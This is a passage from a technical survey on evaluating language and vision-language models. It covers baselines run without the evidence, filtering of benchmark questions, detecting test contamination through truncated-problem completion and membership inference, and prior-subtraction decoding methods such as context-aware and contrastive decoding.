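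The researchers then altered the object named in each question. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present in 99% of the original photographs, 94% of those with the object's pixels blacked out, and 84% of those with a box around it blacked out. Blacking out only the pixels left the object's outline visible, so some of those answers were reasonable. But when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still answered that the original was present 34% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 did so 63% of the time. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the object. POPE passes the no-image test, but a model can still get many of its answers right without using the part of the image that shows the object.

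The log-odds of "yes" also fell when the researchers hid the object, even in many cases where the answer stayed the same. Accuracy misses these changes, just as counting changed answers misses some of a chain of thought's influence.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. For 540 images from existing benchmarks, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the original question in three ways and write a fourth question from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on those written from the image alone. Clues in the original wording can explain little of this 27-point fall, because the six smaller open models in the study answered only 5–9% of the original questions without the images. The new questions were probably harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of their generated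 answers.

A low score without the evidence doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that appear only in the full input. In its examples, the premise sometimes implies the hypothesis "A boy is crying" and sometimes contradicts it, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the answer. But the hypothesis and the word "camera" in the premise together predict a contradiction. A model could learn that pairing without understanding either sentence, and a hypothesis-only test would not detect it.

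### Filtering out the solvable questions

Deleting questions that models can answer without the evidence can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if we remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is not "contradiction". Deletion can also remove easy examples that test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

Lucky guesses are another problem. Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, deletes a question if any of the models under comparison answers it correctly without the image. With three models, it deleted 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro. Even if the text gave no clues and the models guessed independently, each with a 25% chance of being right, it would still delete 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%.

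The remaining questions are also unusual, because all three models got them wrong from the text alone. In many of them, the text may suggest a wrong answer. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA but only 15.4% on the filtered version, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Filtering reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the three benchmarks, but the new margins were small. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's lead of 8 points became a deficit of 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

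*MMGist* is less vulnerable to luck because it averages 40 responses to each question. It deletes a question if the average accuracy without the image is above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions. Yuan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model answered correctly with the image. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders of 27 models was 0.98. A few models moved noticeably. GPT-5, for example, fell from fifth to eighth.

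Filtering against a single model can make comparisons unfair. If researchers delete only the questions that model A can answer without the evidence, model B still gets credit for other questions it can answer that way. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this with 18 pretrained models. Filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, and the rankings changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering with several models from different developers reduces the unfairness.

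Filters also go out of date. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the rest correctly without the images.

### Rewriting questions and reporting both scores

Rewriting a question removes its clues but keeps its subject. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, did this for PoVisLE, a benchmark about Polish culture and language. They reviewed multiple-choice items that models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time when given the image and options but not the question. For these, they wrote more plausible wrong options, added options or made the question open-ended. They also rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image.

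The strongest models still got 40–56% of the multiple-choice items right without the question, compared with 45–66% with it. Guessing can't explain this, because a model had to choose the right answer in every rotation of the options. With four options, random guessing would do that only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). The image and the options together were often enough to identify the answer. Open-ended accuracy was zero without the question and between 1% and 12% without the image. Open-ended questions therefore reveal much less about their answers, but they are harder to grade.

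Rewriting can also introduce errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, added wrong options written by language models. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the right answer was "zero", and a new option, "does not change", was marked wrong. Accuracy across the ten models fell from 79% to 63%, partly because of faulty questions.

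Reporting the scores with and without the evidence is simpler, and it leaves the benchmark intact. A useful report also includes the guessing rate and the exact prompt for the run without evidence. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, it would list 76.0% with images, 47.9% without them and 25% from guessing. The model answered 829 questions correctly without images, and the report should also include how many of those it got wrong with images.

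## Can a baseline show that a model was trained on the test?

GPT-5.1 answered 829 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the images, and there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorised the questions, guessed from clues in their wording, or used general knowledge. The score can't distinguish between these, because all three produce correct answers. Asadi and colleagues' super-guesser did well on X-ray questions that were not in its training data, so a model can score highly without the evidence even if it has never seen the questions.

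Tests for contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in the training data) therefore check whether a model can produce something that subject knowledge wouldn't supply, such as the exact wording of a question. If a model completes a question from a fragment that couldn't determine the rest, it has probably seen the question. But it is hard to judge how much the fragment determines. The ideal baseline is what the same model would produce if it had been trained on the same data without the test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't get this baseline, because they don't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model. Existing methods use substitutes, such as newer questions, other models or the frequency of words in ordinary text.

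### Completing a truncated problem

In the best-known result of this kind, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but it did so for almost none of the problems published after its training.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) checked how often this test gives false alarms. He ran it on seven open-weight models, showing them 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's words. He counted exact matches and also flagged completions whose ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlap, was at least 0.75.

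The overlap test flagged problems far more often when fewer words were missing. With 60% of the problem shown, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems missing at most 8 words, but on only 5.5% of those missing at least 25. False alarms explain only part of this gap, since a model that remembers a problem imperfectly will also match 8 words more easily than 25.

Problems that the models can't have seen give a direct measure of false alarms. Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and the 2025 ones are newer than four. When the models were shown 60% of each problem, no completions matched exactly, but the overlap test flagged 2.1% of completions overall and 6.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. With 80% shown, even exact matching flagged 8.6%, or 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone.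 AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete.

Stock endings explained only 21% of the flags on MATH-500. More often, the visible part of a problem largely determined its ending, for example because the last words repeated a quantity that the problem had already defined. Anand therefore used other models' completions of the same problem as the baseline. He kept a flag only if the median overlap for models from other families was below 0.5. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems for five of the models, with 60% of each problem shown:

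| Model | Exact match | High overlap | High overlap, low for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.8 | 22.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.4 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.0 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.2 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

The comparison removed most flags for the other families but left a clear signal for Qwen2.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the signal was stable, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% as the visible share of the problem rose from 40% to 80%. If the endings had been guessable, the signal would have risen much more steeply, as the number of uncorrected flags did.

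This baseline can also discount real memorization, because if several model families trained on the same copied problem, they will all complete it. This is a realistic concern for MATH-500. Anand took a 15-word passage from each problem that was long enough, searched for it in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and found 53% of the passages. The 11.4% therefore estimates what Qwen2.5 memorized and the other models didn't, which may be less than its total.

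The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, completed only 2.6%. Anand suggests that fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the advantage in solving them, but he didn't measure that advantage.

### Filling in a wrong option

Another test is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to write it. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer, but it shouldn't reveal how the question's author worded a wrong one.

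In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used this test on six models with 513 MMLU questions. They also hid one word of each question and asked the models for it. They flagged a question if a model supplied at least half of the hidden option's tokens or the exact hidden word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of questions, while a web search found only 13.8% of them online with their answers. They concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

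Their baseline was random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word. But language models learn to predict missing words from context, so they can often succeed with a sentence they have never seen. A missing answer option can be predictable too. Some MMLU questions list all four combinations of two true-or-false judgements, so any three options determine the fourth.

DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a scoring problem. It supplied at least half of the hidden option's tokens in 76.6% of cases, the highest rate of the six models, but never an exact option or word. The other five supplied the exact hidden word 50–62% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar call DeepSeek-R1's pattern distributed memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the program compared the hidden text with a long response that contained both reasoning and an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29% on ordinary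 MMLU questions in the same study, barely above guessing, which again suggests that the program misread its answers.

A better baseline would be the model's success rate on new questions of the same style, which researchers should subtract from its rate on the benchmark. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the hidden-option test on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. Models guessed far fewer options correctly than on existing benchmarks, but still guessed some, probably because the options followed a pattern.

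### Comparing likelihoods

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities can check whether it assigns a text unusually high probability without having to generate any output. Texts in the training data are called members, and methods for deciding whether a text is a member are called membership inference attacks because they began as attacks on privacy.

A high probability alone is weak evidence, since simple or common text is probable even if it is new to the model. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the model with a smaller reference model:

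ratio = perplexity under the tested model / perplexity under the reference model

A low ratio means that the text is much more predictable to the tested model than to the reference model, which is a sign of memorisation. Suppose two questions both have a perplexity of 5 under the tested model, but 6 and 20 under the reference model. Their ratios are 0.83 and 0.25, so the second question is more suspicious. If both models split text into the same tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is the negative of the average log-ratio per token, with the reference model as the baseline.

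The reference model in this method was usually trained on the same data, so the method relies on smaller models memorising less. Whatever both models memorised cancels out of the ratio. The ratio can also be low because the larger model predicts difficult text better. A related method replaces the reference model with zlib, a compression program, which identifies repetitive text that any model would predict easily.

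Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, typically the lowest 20%, on the assumption that new text contains a few words the model didn't expect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate the weakness of this with two texts. A new one made of common words such as "boys" and "great" scores −0.88, while one from the training data with words such as "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94, so Min-K% ranks them the wrong way round. Their own method, divergence-based calibration, adjusts for how common each word is:

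token score = −p(token | earlier tokens) × log(frequency of the token in ordinary text)

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.2 scores 2.76 if it makes up one in a million tokens and 0.92 if it makes up one in a hundred. The method averages these scores over the text, counting each distinct token once. It also caps each token's score, and on two of the paper's three benchmarks the cap was 0.01, so both tokens in the example would score 0.01. With a cap this low, the method mostly measures how few tokens the model gave a very low probability, which is close to what Min-K% does.

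### Classifiers that never see the model

The calibration paper's benchmarks had a flaw that was common in this field. One of them, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so a method can separate the two groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with classifiers that had no access to the model. On WikiMIA, one simple rule called a text a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. It found 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, and the best published attack found 43.2%. A classifier that used all the words found 94.7%. Classifiers of this kind beat the best published results on all eight datasets in the study, five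 of which are shown here:

| Dataset | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found by best attack | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, two consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

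Even a one-month difference in date can matter. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from one conference's paper template. The published attacks may have detected memory, but the datasets can't show that they did.

ICLR Blogposts' *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* gives more direct evidence about divergence-based calibration. When members and non-members both came from the same collection of Wikipedia text, the method's AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was 0.542, close to guessing, compared with 0.618 for a reference model. The calibration method's AUC rose to 0.667 when the researchers compared older and newer texts, even though Pythia had trained on neither.

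In better-controlled tests, the signal is small or absent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used Pythia models, which were trained on their data in random order. They took the models partway through training and compared texts from before and after that point. Because the order was random, the two groups differ only in whether the model had been trained on them. None of six attacks did significantly better than guessing on any of five model sizes. The study left out the most powerful kind of attack, which trains many reference models. It cites *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) as showing that this kind can succeed with a great deal of computation.

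In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that did not use the model had an AUC of 0.50, the chance level expected for well-matched groups, and the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, which is encouraging for benchmark audits. But when they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's margin over chance.

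### Reasoning models

Later training can hide contamination that was detectable at first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included half the questions from six maths and science tests, with worked solutions. A detector that used only the model's loss separated these questions from the other half with an AUC of 0.75. After brief GRPO training on unrelated problems, the AUC fell to 0.61. The model still averaged 45.6% on the tests, compared with 40.5% for a model given the same kinds of training without the test questions.

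The researchers traced the effect to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. (RLPR clips the reward instead.) The AUC fell by 14 points with clipping and by 2 without it. In their analysis, clipping mostly affects unusual correct solutions, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. Training then makes the model's ordinary solutions to those questions more probable, until they look much like its solutions to the memorised ones. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop in AUC, and further fine-tuning on other problems didn't hide the contamination.

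Detection was even harder when a finished reasoning model was trained on test questions and chains of thought as a last step. This training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors still performed close to chance. The training raised the probability of the model's solutions about as much for unseen questions as for seen ones. Because the unseen questions were the baseline, the comparison cancelled most of the effect the detectors were meant to measure.

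*From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a similar problem when the contamination came from reinforcement learning. With 64 MATH-500 problems among Qwen2-7B's 640 GRPO training prompts, likelihood-based attacks had little to detect, while ordinary fine-tuning left a far stronger trace. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in the model's internal layers instead. It compares problems from a model's own training set with problems from AIME 2026, so it needs a classifier that doesn't use the model to check that the two sets don't differ in other ways.

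### When no evidence means little

A test that finds nothing may have examined a clean model, or it may have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest share of contaminated questions that an audit can reliably find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the average difference in score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If scores follow a bell curve, the best AUC in *OLMo-Detect*, 0.68, corresponds to an e of about 0.66. An audit of 500 questions could then detect contamination if it affected at least 17% of them. For a single AIME, which has 30 questions, it would have to affect at least 69%.

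These figures are rough. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the formula was unreliable for small numbers of questions, and they recommend simulating the actual test instead. The calculation also requires unseen questions that match the benchmark, and audits often lack either good matches or enough questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports 335 audits with existing methods, of which only 201 gave the correct result. One method gave false alarms when the comparison questions differed in style or source, and another was too weak for sets as small as a benchmark.

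### Planting a random string

Benchmark authors can avoid the search for a matching baseline by preparing one before publication. Zhang, Das and colleagues propose choosing a string at random from a large set, such as all nine-digit numbers, and publishing it with the data. An auditor later checks how probable the model finds that string compared with the alternatives. If the model never saw the data, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank first. For N possible strings, the chance of a false alarm from a ranking in the top k is therefore at most

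k / N

With 1,000 possible strings, the chosen one would rank first by chance at most 0.1% of the time. Because it was chosen at random, the unused strings are a fair baseline, so this bound holds without retraining the model or knowing anything about its other training data.

The method can't help with benchmarks that are already public, and a developer can remove the string before training. A positive result shows only that the model was trained on the published file, not how many answers it memorized or how much they raised its score.

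## When does subtracting the prior remove useful knowledge rather than bias?

For most questions, a model may have good reason to expect one answer before it sees the evidence, because some illnesses, for example, are more common than others, and much of what a model remembers is true. Subtracting the prior can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. It loses nothing useful when the answer is a random string planted in a benchmark, since a model that never saw the benchmark has no reason to expect that string over any other.

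### Ignoring base rates

Suppose a model estimates the probability of each diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, then estimates it again with the test results added.

| Diagnosis | Without tests | With tests | Log-ratio | Context-aware decoding, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.39 |
| Rare illness | 0.01 | 0.10 | +2.30 | 0.55 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.11 | 0.06 |

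The test results made the rare illness ten times as probable as it was before, so the log-ratio ranks it first. But the common illness is still eight times as likely as the rare one. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 80 of every 100 patients with these symptoms and results have the common illness and 10 have the rare one. A doctor who diagnosed them all by log-ratio would misdiagnose 90.

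The test results do point towards the rare illness, but the log-ratio leaves out how common each illness was to begin with. The probability given the test results already accounts for both the results and how common each illness is.

Context-aware decoding adds α times the log-ratio to the log-probability with the evidence, so it makes this mistake by degrees. The rare illness overtakes the common one when

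α > log(0.80 / 0.10) / (2.30 + 0.12) = 2.08 / 2.42 = 0.86

At α = 0.5, the common illness still leads 0.64 to 0.27, but at α = 1 the rare one leads 0.55 to 0.39.

The log-probability with the evidence is itself the baseline plus the log-ratio, so the method's score for an answer can also be written as

log p(y | x) + (1 + α) × log-ratio

In this form, the base rate keeps its full weight and the evidence counts 1 + α times. The last column of the table therefore shows what a doctor should conclude after two independent sets of tests with the same results, but this patient had only one set.

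Counting the evidence twice can still help if the model reacts too weakly to it, as Imran and colleagues found with the small models they tested. If a model makes only a fraction k of the shift it should, setting α to 1/k − 1 corrects it. For example, a model that makes half the shift needs α = 1. But a single α works only if k is about the same for every question.

### Prior-shift correction

Statisticians have a standard method for cases where the base rates really have changed. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a case-control study, in which researchers deliberately recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on these people learns a base rate of 50%, which is far too high for the general population. To correct its output, multiply each probability by the new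 base rate over the old one, then rescale the results to add up to one:

new p(y | x) ∝ old p(y | x) × new base rate of y / old base rate of y

Suppose the classifier gives someone a 90% chance of having the disease, and 1% of the population has it. The products are 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.018 for having the disease and 0.10 × 0.99 / 0.50 = 0.198 for not having it, so the corrected probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or 8.3%.

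The correction assumes that only the base rates changed. The classifier's inputs must have the same distribution as in the study, both among people with the disease and among people without it.

If nobody knows the new base rates, the method estimates them from the new cases. It starts with the training base rates as a first guess, corrects each case's probabilities, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the method estimated its share as 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they used the true share. When the classes were still equally common, the adjustment made almost no difference.

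Full subtraction is a special case of this correction. It divides by the old base rates without replacing them, which gives the same ranking as setting all the new base rates equal. If the three diagnoses were equally common, the rare illness would have a probability of 0.83 after the tests. Partial subtraction is equivalent to using base rates between the old ones and equal ones. At α = 1, context-aware decoding ranks answers as if each base rate had been replaced by its square root, reducing odds of 90 to 1 for the common illness to 9.5 to 1.

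Sometimes the base rates do move in that direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a classifier's results should change with the new base rates. If the rare illness rose from 1% to 10% of patients with these symptoms, its corrected probability after the tests would be 0.55, and it would be the right diagnosis. But the outbreak would be the reason to change the diagnosis, and the number of new cases would determine the size of the correction.

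### When equal base rates are the right assumption

The possible answers may be equally common where the system is used. If an exam spreads its right answers evenly over the letters A to D, a model's general preference for "A" is no evidence about the answer to a particular question, so it is correct to remove all of that preference. The same is true of a preference for whichever label came last in the prompt.

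A developer may also want to treat all the categories as equally important, however common they are. In the diagnosis example, a program that always named the common illness would have 90% accuracy despite misdiagnosing every patient with a different illness. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, instead use the balanced error, which is the average of the categories' error rates and is 67% for this program. As *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) explains, the classifier with the lowest balanced error picks the category with the highest p(category | input) / p(category), which is also the category with the highest log-ratio.

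Under balanced error, missing one patient with the rare illness counts as much as missing 90 with the common one, because the common illness is 90 times as frequent. That weighting may be reasonable if the rare illness is dangerous and treatable, but if it is mild, the weighting would cause many wrong diagnoses for little benefit. A developer who knows how bad each kind of mistake is can weight the mistakes directly by that instead.

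Subtraction also needs accurate probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the adjusted predictions are unbiased only if the original model is calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. An overconfident model exaggerates some differences in probability, and dividing by the base rates doesn't undo that.

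Benchmarks can make equal base rates look more reasonable than they are. In POPE, half of the objects in the questions are present by design, which favours a model that says "yes" half of the time. In ordinary use, people might ask mostly about objects they can see. On VQA-CP, methods scored higher for favouring rare answers.

### Documents that are sometimes wrong

For a question about a document, the relevant base rates are how often such documents are right and how often the model's memory is right. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) notes that both answers faithfully repeated pages the system had found, a joke on a forum and a satirical article. A method that made the model follow its sources more closely would have made these answers more likely.

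Their argument uses a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With this score, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Let π be the share of documents that are right. The average score of a method that ignores π is

score(π) = π × score with right documents + (1 − π) × score with wrong documents

which is a straight line. Always repeating the document scores −1 when π is 0 and +1 when π is 1. Always declining scores 0 throughout. Someone who knows π can decline when it is below one half and repeat the document when it is above, so their score stays at 0 and then rises. The best attainable score is the upper edge of all such lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex: it can bend upwards but never downwards. A fixed method can touch this edge but falls below it wherever another method would be better.

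The proof assumes that systems differ only in π, and that right and wrong documents are otherwise alike everywhere. It also doesn't show how far real methods fall below the edge. To measure that gap, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. Each question comes with a small set of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the researchers vary only those facts. One version is correct, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces that fact with a false one, and one contains both the true and the false fact. They also ask each question without any facts to find out what the model already knew.

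The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for Llama 3.1 8B on 675 questions. GenRead answers from memory alone, and Astute RAG combines the supplied facts with passages the model writes from memory.

| Method | Correct facts | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 |
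| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 |

AdaCAD scored higher than any other existing method when the sources were correct, but 42 points lower than plain reading when they were false. Interpolating linearly between these scores shows when subtracting the prior helps on a mix of correct and false sources. AdaCAD beats plain reading when more than 79% of the sources are correct, and context-aware decoding does so above 85%. Astute RAG beats plain reading only when fewer than 23% are correct.

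### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

AdaCAD was supposed to adapt its strength to each conflict, but it measures conflict with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. Suppose a model gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1 from memory, and the reverse after reading a document. The divergence is 0.53, and it would also be 0.53 if the memory favoured Lyon and the document Paris. If Paris is correct, the model should keep its first answer in the first case and change it in the second, but AdaCAD uses the same strength in both.

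The divergence could still be useful for this purpose despite its symmetry if, in practice, large divergences occur mostly when the document is right. Pham and Tran therefore checked the strength that AdaCAD set at the first word of its answers. The strength, which can be at most 0.69 in their version, averaged 0.069 higher with a false fact than with correct ones for the same question, so a higher value is a weak sign of a false fact. But among the questions with a false fact, the strength was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't.

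The clearest damage was on the 267 questions with a false fact that Llama could answer correctly on its own. These are the percentages of each outcome:

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 12.0 | 68.2 | 19.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 11.2 | 40.8 | 47.9 |
| AdaCAD | 12.7 | 17.6 | 69.7 |

All three methods rarely gave the right answer, so plain reading didn't make good use of the model's knowledge either. It did better because it usually declined to answer. When the facts were correct, this tendency to decline made it miss some right answers. AdaCAD got 92.8% of these 267 questions right, compared with 81.1% for plain reading.

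The subtraction may not explain the whole difference. Plain reading used a prompt that told the model exactly how to decline, while both subtraction methods used AdaCAD's prompts. The comparison doesn't include ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompts. Context-aware decoding, with α fixed at 1, also subtracted more than AdaCAD but gave fewer wrong answers. On questions with a false fact, AdaCAD's score fell from −38.2 in the third where the subtraction was weakest at the answer's first word to −79.1 in the third where it was strongest. This pattern disappeared when the researchers averaged the strength over all the words of an answer.

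### A prior that the user can set

Pham and Tran propose keeping the supplied facts and the model's learned knowledge separate until the end. Before answering, the model writes short notes on the question from memory six times, because facts it has learned should recur more often than guesses. A small trained model estimates how likely each note is to be true. The language model then reads the supplied facts along with the notes, which are marked with phrases such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure", and states separately what is in the supplied facts and what comes from memory.

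A second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It learned from data in which 25% of the sources were entirely correct, so the system adjusts answers that come from the supplied facts for the π that the user expects:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of 0.25

This applies prior-shift correction to the reliability of a source. If the selector gives an answer a probability of 0.40, the system declines to answer. If the user says that 90% of sources are reliable, the probability rises to 0.95 and the system gives the answer.

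With π set to 0.25, the system using Llama scored 35.0 over all four versions of the facts, compared with 27.5 for the best existing method. Using the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scored 45.3, compared with 29.4. On the 267 questions above, it was right 32.2% of the time and wrong 16.5% of the time. In mixtures of correct and false facts, with π set to the true share, the system using Qwen led by 25.8 points when a quarter of the sources were correct and by 21.3 points when half were.

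Most of this gain came from getting the model to write down what it knew. Without the notes, the score with Qwen fell to 23.6, about the same as plain reading's 22.6. The exact value of π mattered less. With Llama, the overall score stayed between 33.3 and 35.0 for any setting from 0.1 to 0.5, which helps because few users would know the true share. The researchers developed the system on GRACE, so they describe its scores there as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere.

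The gains disappear as the share of correct sources approaches 100%, because following the sources is already the best policy. At 99%, the system's lead with Qwen shrank to a statistically unclear 1.5 points. The notes also can't help if the model doesn't know the subject. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and plain reading scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 brought the system up to 8.8. On the types of GRACE questions that the models knew little about, the system only tied with the best alternative.

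The remaining weakness is the selector's calibration. On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contain planted errors, the system beat AdaCAD by 21.3 points with Llama, but GenRead did better than both by ignoring the documents and declining 62% of the questions. The selector was trained on database facts, and it gave its answers on these passages an average probability of 0.49, when only 18% were right. Changing π moved the estimates in the right direction, but not far enough.

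### Blindness to obvious answers

Subtraction can also remove useful knowledge when the baseline is a smaller model. Contrastive decoding discounts whatever a small "amateur" model and a large "expert" model both rate as likely, including easy correct answers. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls this "obvious blindness". In its example, the clues in a simple question point to "bees", and even a tiny model gives that answer a high probability. Only the large model also rates "invertebrates" as plausible, though it is a rarer word that fits the clues less well. Because the amateur gives "invertebrates" such a low score, the subtraction ranks it above "bees".

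The plausibility constraint may not stop the subtraction from rejecting an obvious correct answer. In an invented example, the expert gives "bees" a probability of 0.50 and "invertebrates" 0.10, while the amateur gives them 0.40 and 0.002. The usual cutoff would be 0.05 here, which keeps both words. The log-ratio is 0.22 for "bees" and 3.91 for "invertebrates", so "invertebrates" scores higher even though the expert prefers "bees". A stricter cutoff would keep the obvious answer, but it would also remove many reasonable alternatives and make longer texts less varied.

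Chang and colleagues explain both the successes and the failures by treating the subtraction as a forecast for a larger model. If a word's raw score rises from the small model to the large one, the subtraction in effect extends that rise to a still larger model. They prove that the forecast is exact if each score changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Under that condition, for an expert with 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur with 70 million, subtracting half of the amateur's scores gives a forecast for a model with about 680 billion parameters, while subtracting a quarter gives one for a model with about 32 billion.

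A straight line through the two models' scores overestimates a word like "invertebrates". The word's score climbs steeply from the small model to the large one because the small model gives it very little probability, but a very large model wouldn't keep raising it until it passed the better answer. Asymptotic probability decoding corrects this by adding models of intermediate size and fitting a curve that levels off. To avoid running all these models for every word, the method trains the small model, called the amateur, so that the usual subtraction gives roughly the levelled-off value.

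The science test QASC is a useful check because researchers can make the same questions easier by supplying the relevant facts. The measure is the perplexity of the right answer, so lower is better.

| Method | Question only | Question and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B alone | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 7.77 | 5.02 |

On the harder version, ordinary subtraction did as well as the new method. With the facts supplied, ordinary subtraction gained almost nothing, although there was still room to improve. This fits the idea that it penalises answers that have become obvious. The effect on accuracy was smaller, with the three methods scoring 85.6%, 86.2% and 87.4% when given the facts.

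### Arbitrating between document and memory

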